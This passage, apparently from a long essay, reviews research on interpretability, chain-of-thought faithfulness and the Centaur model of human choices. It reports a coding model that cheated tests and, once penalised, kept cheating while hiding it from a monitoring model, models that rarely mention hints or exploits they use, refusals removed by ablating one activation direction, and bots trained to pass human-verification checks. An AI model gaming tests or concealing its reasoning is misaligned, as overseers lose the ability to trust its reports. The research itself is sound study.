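The same theory applies to trained neural networks. He and his colleagues trained 30 small networks to classify sequences of 0s and 1s by whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 did so perfectly. To find out which of a network's six hidden units carried the running count, they used an *interchange intervention*. Suppose the network has processed 110, which has an even number of 1s, and in a separate run has processed 100, which has an odd number. The experimenters copy the activity of two units from the second run into the first and let the network process the rest of the first sequence. If the output is then correct for a sequence that began with 100, those two units carried the count.

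They counted a set of units as sufficient if this worked in more than 90 percent of cases. Ten of the networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In some networks the number changed during training while accuracy stayed the same, so a test of accuracy would not have detected the change.

He and colleagues tried the method on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. One task was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Before each live test, the researchers wrote down a claim of the form "at most so many heads are enough" and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of 223 such claims,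 using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 percent of them, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

Models with the same skill again used different circuits. Three models from one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The one with 1.5 billion parameters uses exactly two heads for this, while the smaller and larger models each use exactly three. Most of the work is in showing that these numbers are exact. An experimenter can show that three heads are enough by finding one set that works, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair. Ruling out the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

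One of the certified claims has a practical use because it shows that a model's refusals can depend on something easy to remove, which its refusal rate doesn't reveal. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues removed a single direction from each model's internal activity, meaning one pattern across many units. Refusals fell from between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests to at most 1.4 percent.

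These results are stronger than a comparison of outputs could give, but they concern which components carry an answer and reveal little about how the components compute it. Two networks that both need three units might use them quite differently. The count also depends on the 90 percent threshold. Two versions of GPT-2, an older language model, differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Both need two heads at that threshold, but their counts can differ at 95 percent. Careless testing would also make the results uncertain again. When experimenters tried each candidate set on 100 prompts and took the measured result as the true one, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time.

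### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Explaining how a single network works is slow, and two explanations may use different terms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore try to determine whether two networks work the same way without first explaining how either one works. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

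The test first alters parts of network A that don't affect its behaviour on the task, producing a variant that should work as A does. It then compares internal activity to see whether A is closer to this variant than to network B. The test repeats this comparison with many variants of both networks. If A and B work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other network only about half the time, and the pair scores close to 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

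Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two others look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. So the score seems to reflect how much the algorithms differ, which fits the idea that process equivalence is a matter of degree.

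They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that the families solve this task with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters matched one with 160 million, so on this task a researcher could study the small model to learn about the large one.

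The method relies on some interpretation, since someone has to know which parts of a network are irrelevant before altering them. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this from the earlier studies. Any claim that a network implements a given algorithm also faces a problem. Sun and Toneva cite a result from Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions, any network can count as implementing any algorithm if investigators may pair the network's internal states with the algorithm's steps however they like. This is close to Pylyshyn's worry that a modeller with enough freedom can fit anything. Investigators avoid this problem by restricting the permitted pairings in advance, but their conclusions then hold only relative to that restriction.

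### The system's own account

People do not always describe their own thinking accurately, so asking them how they reached a judgment can mislead, though it is much easier than other methods. Buller reviews experiments from 1977 in which Nisbett and Wilson influenced people's judgments and then asked them what had affected them. The subjects consistently failed to mention influences that the experimenters had shown to affect their judgments. Other people, who had only read a description of the experiment, predicted the same explanations that the subjects gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the subjects had not observed their own thinking at all and were offering a plausible theory of it.

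Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that this does not apply to tasks that people work through deliberately, because the steps then leave traces in short-term memory that people can report as they go. Buller points out that even a truthful report may not include the basic steps. For example, a pupil can say "seven times 3 is 21" without knowing how they came up with 21.

Many language models now write out steps before giving an answer, a practice called chain of thought. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which this written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. The steps can be correct, clear and helpful without being faithful.

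Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while a parallel path worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. People add this way on paper, and the model had presumably learned the description from their explanations. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, the model gave a plausible explanation that did not match the process behind its answer.

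That explanation came after the answer. Other experimenters have tested reasoning that comes before the answer. They add something to a question that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions the addition. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A), which made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions. In another version, the question came with a suggested answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

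In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They inserted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When the hint was left out, a reader could not have learned from the reasoning what had decided the answer, though the rest of it may still have been true.

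Work from 2026 gives little reason to assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer, though the models studied are now old. Richardson and colleagues' review describes written reasoning as often unfaithful and adds that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones. It also discusses debates among several similar models, in which a round of debate does not change the models' expected belief and so adds little to a majority vote. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) cites a study by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro from the same year on moments when a model appears to notice its own mistake and change course. Such moments may be rarer and matter less than researchers had thought, and may reflect unstable computation more than self-correction.

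### When the written steps do real work

The hint experiments have an important limitation. A model can use a remark like "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, but it can't always do a long calculation that way. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so if a problem takes more than that, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the process, like the columns on the clerk's paper.

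Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They changed the hints so that a model had to work something out before it could use them. This working then appeared in the models' written reasoning. Models could learn to disguise it, but only with considerable help from the experimenters. A model can add 36 and 59, or use the professor's remark, without writing out any steps, so those two cases are a poor guide to harder problems.

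Another test is to intervene on the written steps, as one would on any other internal state. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It often did on some tasks but rarely on others, so whether the written steps matter has to be established for each kind of task. Even where they do matter, the model could also depend on a hint it never mentions.

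### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Developers can train a model by rewarding correct final answers or by rewarding good steps. Rewarding steps avoids giving credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared two automatic graders for mathematical solutions. One had learned from people's ratings of each step, and the other only from whether final answers were right. When each grader chose among many attempts at a problem, the step-based grader picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time and the answer-based grader 72 percent.

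A grader of written steps sees only the text. It can check whether "carry the 1" is right at that point in the solution, but not whether any carrying took place inside the model. A model that computes as its steps describe earns the same reward as one that computes in some other way and writes steps that score just as well, so training on that reward can produce either.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a model to write code, and it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. At first the model stated its plan openly in its written reasoning, and another model that read the reasoning caught much of the cheating. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed that the model intended to cheat. With enough of this training,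 the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it, so its reasoning looked better but was less informative.

Rewarding only the answers avoids this pressure but doesn't guarantee a faithful account. When Chen and colleagues trained a model that way, it mentioned the hints it used more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In a separate experiment, they trained models in settings with a built-in way to cheat. The models learned to use it on more than 99 percent of problems, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time. Richardson and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends largely on how developers train a model, so anyone using written reasoning as evidence should ask what the developer rewarded.

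### Defining reasoning by its steps

Lawrence and Maasch think that much of the confusion comes from calling a system's behaviour "reasoning" without defining the word. They propose defining it as a process of choosing rules and applying them to current beliefs and evidence to reach new beliefs. A step is *valid* if it results from applying one of the system's rules exactly, and *sound* if its premises are also true. A clerk who multiplies correctly from a misread invoice reasons validly but not soundly. A clerk who usually remembers to carry digits but sometimes forgets isn't applying the rule exactly, even when the answer is right.

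They call a system that produces reasoning-like text without following valid steps a "reasoning zombie", after the philosophers' zombie that behaves like a conscious being but has no experience. They believe imperfect ones already exist, but don't try to settle whether current reasoning models are among them. They accept that a zombie is good enough for some purposes, but they worry about uses such as medicine and policing, where unusual cases matter and a benchmark covers only a finite number of them.

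The definition allows rules that people didn't write. The second thesis of *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch's July 2026 talk on the paper, is that reasoning is a learnable rule-based process. A system may learn its rules from data, revise them, and even choose among them at random.

Other researchers define reasoning differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a search whose structure depends on the problem's difficulty, and separates it from memorization and comprehension, which can also produce correct answers but need no explicit series of steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning can consist purely of imitating the principles of reasoning, as when people use a learned shortcut without understanding why it works. It grants that reasoning without understanding remains brittle. On this view, a system could count as reasoning and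 still be what Lawrence and Maasch call a zombie.

Lawrence and Maasch's definition may be too broad to exclude much. "Find the row, find the column, return the entry" is a rule, and the clerk with the printed table applies it exactly. The definition separates that clerk from the one who does long multiplication only if the investigator first says which rules are supposed to be in use. Lawrence and Maasch do require the researcher to do this, so their proposal is useful in practice because it makes anyone who makes a claim about reasoning name the rules involved.

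Exactness is also hard to establish in a trained network, whether from the outside or the inside. He et al. could certify that a set of heads works more than 90 percent of the time because a rival mechanism that works exactly 90 percent of the time gives measurably different results. A claim that a rule works every time has rivals that fail once in a million cases, once in a billion, and so on without limit. As the failures get rarer, the evidence each trial gives against the rival shrinks toward zero, so sampling alone cannot certify the claim. An investigator would need a proof about the system's design, which is easier to get when someone has built the system for the purpose. Lawrence and Maasch's example is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules.

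## Do language models that match people's answers reach them as people do?

In 2025, a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published Centaur, a language model that imitates how people behave in psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had built. There is much less evidence that it reaches those choices the way people do.

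### How Centaur learned to predict people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They gathered the records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. One text introduces two slot machines, B and C, then reports that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, and continues like this through the session. They then *fine-tuned* Llama on these texts, training it further to assign higher probabilities to the choices people had made.

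They trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur receives everything up to that point, including the same person's earlier choices, and assigns each option a probability. Fit is measured by the *negative log-likelihood*, which is −log *p* for each choice, where *p* is the probability Centaur gave to the option the person chose. The overall score is the average over all choices, and lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69, while giving the actual choice a probability of only 1 percent scores 4.6, so confident mistakes worsen the score sharply.

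Centaur averaged 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. The specialised models, which are psychologists' theories of particular tasks written as equations, averaged 0.56. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the option the person chose, while the specialised models gave it about 57 percent. The improvement is moderate, but Centaur did better in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. When the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In a gambling task with three options, when none of the similar tasks in its training data had three, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of the training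 data.

Binz and colleagues claimed less for Centaur in the published paper than in their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*. The preprint introduced the model straight after observing that psychology had no single model of the human mind "in its entirety". The published paper presents it as a model of human behaviour across many domains and leaves turning it into a unified theory of cognition to future research. It suggests studying Centaur's internal workings for hypotheses about people, which experimenters would then have to test. That is more cautious than the title of Helmholtz Munich's own web page, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

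### Taking away the instructions

People need to know what a task is to do it. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur also needs this information to predict what people do. They picked the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one, participants read how leafy and branchy a tree is, press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and then learn how many points planting it earned or would have earned. They altered the text of the tasks in three ways and measured how well Centaur still predicted what people had done.

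| Version | What Centaur read | Tasks on which it beat the specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions, events and past choices | 4 of 4 |
| No instructions | Events and past choices | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | Only the keys the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | An order always to answer J, then events and past choices | 4 of 4 |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. Their best evidence is the "choices only" version. In that version, Centaur reads nothing about trees, gardens or points, so it cannot be working out which trees to plant, yet it still beat models designed for the purpose on two tasks.

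A person's past choices alone can help predict the next one. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80 percent of the time. On a task with two options, a model using only this habit would score 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). Centaur can pick up a particular person's habits from earlier in the session. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but here the specialised models had to predict people they had never been fitted to. Some of Centaur's lead may therefore come from having more information about each person rather than from a better account of how people do the task.

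The version without instructions is less damaging, because the remaining text reveals much of the task. Anyone who reads that a participant rejected a tree and missed out on 50 points can guess what the participant was supposed to do.

The result with the misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding reasoned that a model that followed the instruction would answer J every time and so predict people badly. But the participants never received this instruction, and the rest of the text showed them pressing other keys too. Someone trying to predict their next choice would do best to ignore the instruction, and Centaur was trained to make such predictions. The result is good evidence that Centaur does not follow instructions as a participant would, but weaker evidence that it cannot understand them.

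Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions on all four tasks. So it does use the instructions and descriptions, though Liu and Ding note that the original text may have helped only because it looked more like the training data. They do not think their results rule out the general approach, and they recommend testing such models on unusual inputs.

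### Predicting a choice and making one

In all of these tests, Centaur's input included the person's actual earlier choices when it predicted the next one, which is help a participant doesn't have. Namazova and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session, in which the model's own choices and their consequences become its input for the next choice.

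A rule can predict a person's choices almost perfectly without learning anything from rewards. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until trial 50, when the odds reverse without warning. The participant chooses the first machine every time until trial 54, then switches to the second for good. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would get 98 of the 99 choices after the first one right. If the rule played by itself, it would stay with its first machine forever, because rewards don't affect its choices.

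Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind. It predicted choices better than Llama, but when it made its own choices it adapted only weakly to the reversal, less convincingly than Llama did, and in some runs it never switched. For this task they compared the models with a simple learning model rather than with people, so the result is more direct evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it behaves differently from people.

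They did use human data for two other tasks. In the *horizon task*, participants make four choices that the experimenter dictates, then either one or six free choices. People with six choices left explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices did not show this effect. In the *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, participants work out an unstated rule for matching cards, such as matching by colour, and must notice when it changes. Centaur kept applying the old rule after a change more often than people do, and it also stopped following correct rules more often.

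Binz and colleagues had also tested generation, with better results. In their version of the horizon task, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and Centaur was about as inclined as people to try the option it knew less about. In another task, separate runs of Centaur varied in strategy much as people do. The two teams' findings on the horizon task are hard to reconcile fully, but they may differ partly because the teams measured different things. A model can earn a human-like total without its choices changing from trial to trial as people's do. Anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants would need to check that it reproduces the particular effect they care about.

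### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that imitated people perfectly might not tell psychologists much about them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. It also objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. In the team's tests, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and gave response times of 1 millisecond, according to a 2025 news report in *Science* by Cathleen O'Grady.

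Centaur's response times are numbers it writes as text, not measurements of how long it took. It can write them because some of its training texts state how many milliseconds a participant needed to press a key. The prediction of 1 millisecond is still a bad one about people. The digit result is better evidence about process, because a system that can look back over a long text doesn't need the strategies people use to cope with a small memory.

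Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that serious theories of memory rule some results out, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. They think Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this as easily as it learns real data. If so, its success with real data does not show what people's limits are.

Binz and colleagues also recorded Centaur's internal activity during a task and used it to predict brain scans of 94 people who had done the same task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. Orr and colleagues reply that this required a separate statistical model for each person and each brain region. They think the match reflects the demands of the task rather than a shared way of doing it. The experiment also didn't include an intervention to test whether the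 matching activity affects Centaur's choices. The result gives some reason to look for a shared process, but falls far short of showing that one exists.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), a later article by Orr and colleagues, applies Pylyshyn's strong equivalence to Centaur. It imagines a demon that can describe exactly how any agent carries out any task. In all 160 experiments, the demon sees Centaur doing the same task, which is reading the beginning of a story about a participant and adding the next word. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is not general across domains and is only good at finishing one kind of story.

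This argument is too quick, because it depends on how much detail is used to describe the tasks. Every task that Centaur does consists of producing words one after another, but every task in a psychology laboratory might similarly be described as looking at a screen and pressing keys. That description wouldn't show that people use the same process to memorize digits and to gamble. Centaur might also use different internal components for different experiments, and only an investigation of those components could settle the matter. The demon is more convincing about Centaur's position in the experiment, because Centaur doesn't want the points as a participant does, but predicts what somebody who wants them will do.

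### Similar scores without the special training

If models without Centaur's special training predict people about as well as Centaur does, a good score is weaker evidence that the training gave Centaur human-like processes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose language models that had not been fine-tuned on the 160 experiments, though all had learned from large amounts of human writing. The models did the "two-step" task, in which a first choice leads with some probability to one of two places, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Each model could look up information about the task's rewards.

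The five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on this task, compared with 0.51 for Centaur, 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.63 for Llama. They achieved roughly 40 to 70 percent of Centaur's improvement over the specialised model. Da Pelo and colleagues see this as a warning against what they call the *ascription fallacy*, the mistake of explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people.

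The warning is sound, but the experiment gives it only modest support. It covers one task and 300 decisions, and four of the five models were significantly worse than Centaur. The scores are also not strictly comparable, because Binz and colleagues read the probabilities directly from Centaur, while Da Pelo and colleagues estimated them by asking each model for every decision 150 times. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current trial's reward from the information two of the models could look up, the scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. The models' performance therefore depended heavily on what the experimenters supplied.

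Da Pelo and colleagues also graded how closely Centaur's design follows the mechanisms in standard theories of the two-step task. On a scale from 0 to 1, Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance but 0.17 for structure. They gave it no credit for learning from each reward because its parameters stay fixed during a session, and none for planning ahead because it has no explicit representation of where each choice leads. They graded the architecture and did not look for these mechanisms in Centaur's internal activity. A network with fixed parameters can still keep a running tally in that activity, as the small networks that count 1s do. The low grade shows that nobody built these mechanisms into Centaur, but training might have produced something like them.

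### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and AI agents that do equally well on a task can still be told apart. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), each of which did the full set 50 times. The tasks included mental rotation, remembering digits and picking out the right images in a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

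For each task, Rmus and colleagues recorded one overall score, such as accuracy, and several measures of how the participant did the task. In a gambling task, for example, they measured how often the participant repeated a choice after winning and changed it after losing. In the CAPTCHA, they looked at the order in which the participant clicked the images.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the overall scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. For each task, Rmus and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell people from agents. They measured its success by the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent's run. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.55 when the classifier used only the overall score and 0.88 when it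 used the process measures.

So two groups can have nearly the same average score and still behave in clearly different ways. But the order of someone's clicks and their accuracy on hard versus easy items are also outputs, so this is not quite a case of equal outputs from different processes. The people and agents matched only in a summary of their outputs and differed in a more detailed record of them. Like reaction times, such a record can be good evidence about a process, though it doesn't show the process directly.

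Some of the difference, including some of the unusual clicking, may also come from how the agents took part. They received screenshots and wrote out their actions, which another program turned into clicks, while people used a mouse or keyboard. The three agents date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a human-verification company, so an independent replication would be valuable. Two of the four, Rmus and Griffiths, also worked on Centaur.

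### Training a model to look human

A company that uses process measures to keep out bots has to expect that someone will train a bot to pass. Rmus and colleagues tried this with three tasks that can be written as text, so that Centaur could take part. They trained openly available models of five sizes in two ways. One method taught a model to imitate people's individual choices. The other also penalized the model when its process measures over a whole session differed from the human average.

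In the gambling task, for instance, the player picks cards from four decks. If the model picked deck C last time and now gives C a probability of 0.30, its tendency to repeat its choice on this trial is counted as 30 percent. Training moves the model's average tendency over the session toward people's average.

The table gives the results on the measures used in training. Distance is the gap between the model's average and people's, in standard deviations, averaged over the measures. The last column shows how many sessions a classifier classified as human.

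| System | Distance from people | Sessions classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Models trained on choices | 0.40 | 42% |
| Models trained on choices and process measures | 0.22 | 66% |

Centaur came much closer to people than the general-purpose agents did, although its training targeted only choices. This is some of the best evidence in its favour, because it suggests that imitating enough choices also brings a model closer to the patterns behind them. Its distance from people was smallest (0.15) on a task about how much information to gather before deciding, and largest (0.76) on the card-sorting test, where Namazova and colleagues also found it unlike people.

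The models trained on process measures looked the most human, but mainly on those measures. When Rmus and colleagues tested these models on measures held back from training, the classifier classified 39 percent of their sessions as human, compared with 34 percent for the models trained only on choices. When they trained models on one task and tested them on another, the figures fell to 20 and 17 percent. If the models had learned to make decisions as people do, more of the resemblance should have carried over to the held-back measures and the new task.

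Given these results, once a developer has trained a model on a process measure, a match on that measure is no better evidence of a shared process than a match on answers. Similarly, a pupil who knows that the teacher looks for crossed-out carries can copy answers from a table and add some crossings-out. Tests are more informative when they use measures or tasks that the developer did not train for, which is why Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks.

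### Simulated participants

Psychologists could make good use of a model that behaved like people even if it worked quite differently, because a simulated participant only has to produce realistic behaviour, not explain it. Namazova and colleagues, who are critical of Centaur, grant that such a model could be useful. They compare it with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

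Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to pilot experiments. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher could try several designs on the model, see which is likely to produce the largest effect and estimate how many participants the study needs. The model's errors would often be tolerable, because the researcher would then run the study with real people, whose responses could reveal those errors. A researcher who skipped the real participants would lose that check.

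Piloting still requires the model to produce the effect in question. A model that sometimes fails to switch machines at all would be of little help in designing a study of how people respond to reversed odds. Pilots would be most useful for experiments unlike any that people have run before, but the model has been tested least on those. Centaur also reads text descriptions of experiments that many participants saw as pictures or timed displays. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has given people the text versions to see whether they behave the same way.

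Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve an explanation of human behaviour, a use that does not require Centaur to work as people do. In the experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. Given the data, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters and on which lower is better.

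Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly but the new model had not. In these cases people had followed a better expert over the majority. For example, some chose a product that only the first and fourth experts had recommended over one that the other three experts had recommended but the first had not. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a reader can understand how it works.

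The researchers used Centaur here to see how much of people's behaviour was predictable and where the simpler model went wrong. A lookup table with equally good predictions could have served the same purpose. The explanation came from the researchers, and it would be just as good if Centaur's process were nothing like a person's. This answers part of the objection from Bowers and colleagues, since a model that explains nothing by itself can still help people find an explanation. It is hard to judge from one case how much such a model can help in general.

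### Mechanistic chauvinism

Some of Centaur's critics fault a model for using different mechanisms from people. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that this can be a prejudice. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistake of denying that a language model is competent at something merely because it does it differently from people. They also warn against overlooking incidental obstacles, such as a badly worded question, that can make a competent model fail a test.

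Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. Few people add this way, but if the method gives correct sums across a wide range of numbers, it would be odd to say that the model can't add. A critic who expects the method to fail should specify which numbers it would fail on, then test the model on them.

The charge does not answer every criticism of Centaur, however, because some claims made for it are about people. If someone proposes Haiku's method as an account of how children learn to add, it is fair to object that children don't add that way, however accurate the method is. Likewise, remembering 256 digits is a serious defect in a model of human memory, though not in a machine that has to remember things. Millière and Rathkopf's warning defends the claim that a model is good at a task, but it doesn't support the claim that the model does the task as a person would.

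## When should the origin of a result change what we believe?

The origin of a result matters to our belief in a claim when it affects how likely we would be to see that result if the claim were true or if it were false.

Suppose last week's stock sheet listed 391 bottles, and the warehouse manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the number has changed since then. This week's sheet also says 391. One clerk counts the bottles, and writes 391 in 95 percent of the weeks when there are 391 bottles and in 1 percent of the weeks when there aren't. Another clerk copies last week's sheet, and so would write 391 in either case. This week's sheet is therefore good evidence that there are still 391 bottles if the first clerk wrote it, but no evidence if the second did.

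Bayes' theorem says how much the manager's belief should change. Write H for the claim, E for the result, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

For the clerk who counts, this is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or 99 percent. For the clerk who copies, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), so the manager should stay at 50 percent. If the manager doesn't know who wrote the sheet and thinks either clerk equally likely, the answer is 66 percent. Finding out who wrote it would move the manager's belief up to 99 percent or down to 50, although the number on the sheet stays the same.

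The theorem is simpler in terms of odds. The odds on H after seeing E are the earlier odds multiplied by P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), which is called the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is 95 for the clerk who counts and 1 for the clerk who copies. Since only the ratio matters, a difference in origin that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor does not change how much we should believe H.

One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once we know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. While it runs, the pavement has a 90 percent chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90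 percent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that. In the same way, once the manager has carefully counted the bottles, it hardly matters which clerk wrote the sheet.

### Two hosts and the same open door

The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case in which the same observation supports different conclusions. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2.

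In the standard Monty Hall problem, the host knows where the car is and always opens a door the contestant didn't choose, revealing a goat. If both unchosen doors have goats behind them, the host picks one at random. *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) compares this with a host who slips on a banana peel and accidentally pushes open one of the two unchosen doors, which happens to reveal a goat. The table gives the probability that each host opens door 3 and reveals a goat, for each possible location of the car.

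| Car's location | Host who always reveals a goat | Host who slips |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three locations started out equally likely, so their new probabilities are proportional to the numbers in each column. With the first host, door 2 is twice as likely as door 1, and switching wins 2/3 of the time. With the second, the two doors are equally likely, and switching wins half the time.

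We can check this by imagining 300 games. In 100 of them, the car is behind the contestant's door, so switching loses. If the host always reveals a goat, switching wins the other 200. If the host slips and opens a door by accident, the accident exposes the car in about 100 of those 200 games. We exclude these because the contestant saw a goat, which leaves about 100 games that switching wins and 100 that it loses.

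In *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, Pynes argues, against Rosenthal, that the version with the accident is logically equivalent to the original. It would be if the accident could never expose the car. But if the host could have knocked open any door other than the contestant's, the 100 games in which the car appears are possible, and leaving them out changes the answer.

Rosenthal calls a popular argument for switching "shaky" because it seems to apply equally well to the host who slips, where it gives the wrong answer. According to this argument, the contestant's first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, opening another door can't change this, and door 2 must therefore have the remaining 2/3. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found similar shortcuts in many works by mathematicians and philosophers. They trace the mistake to neglect of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's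 principle of total evidence, which requires using all the evidence. The contestant has learned both that door 3 hides a goat and that a host with particular habits opened it.

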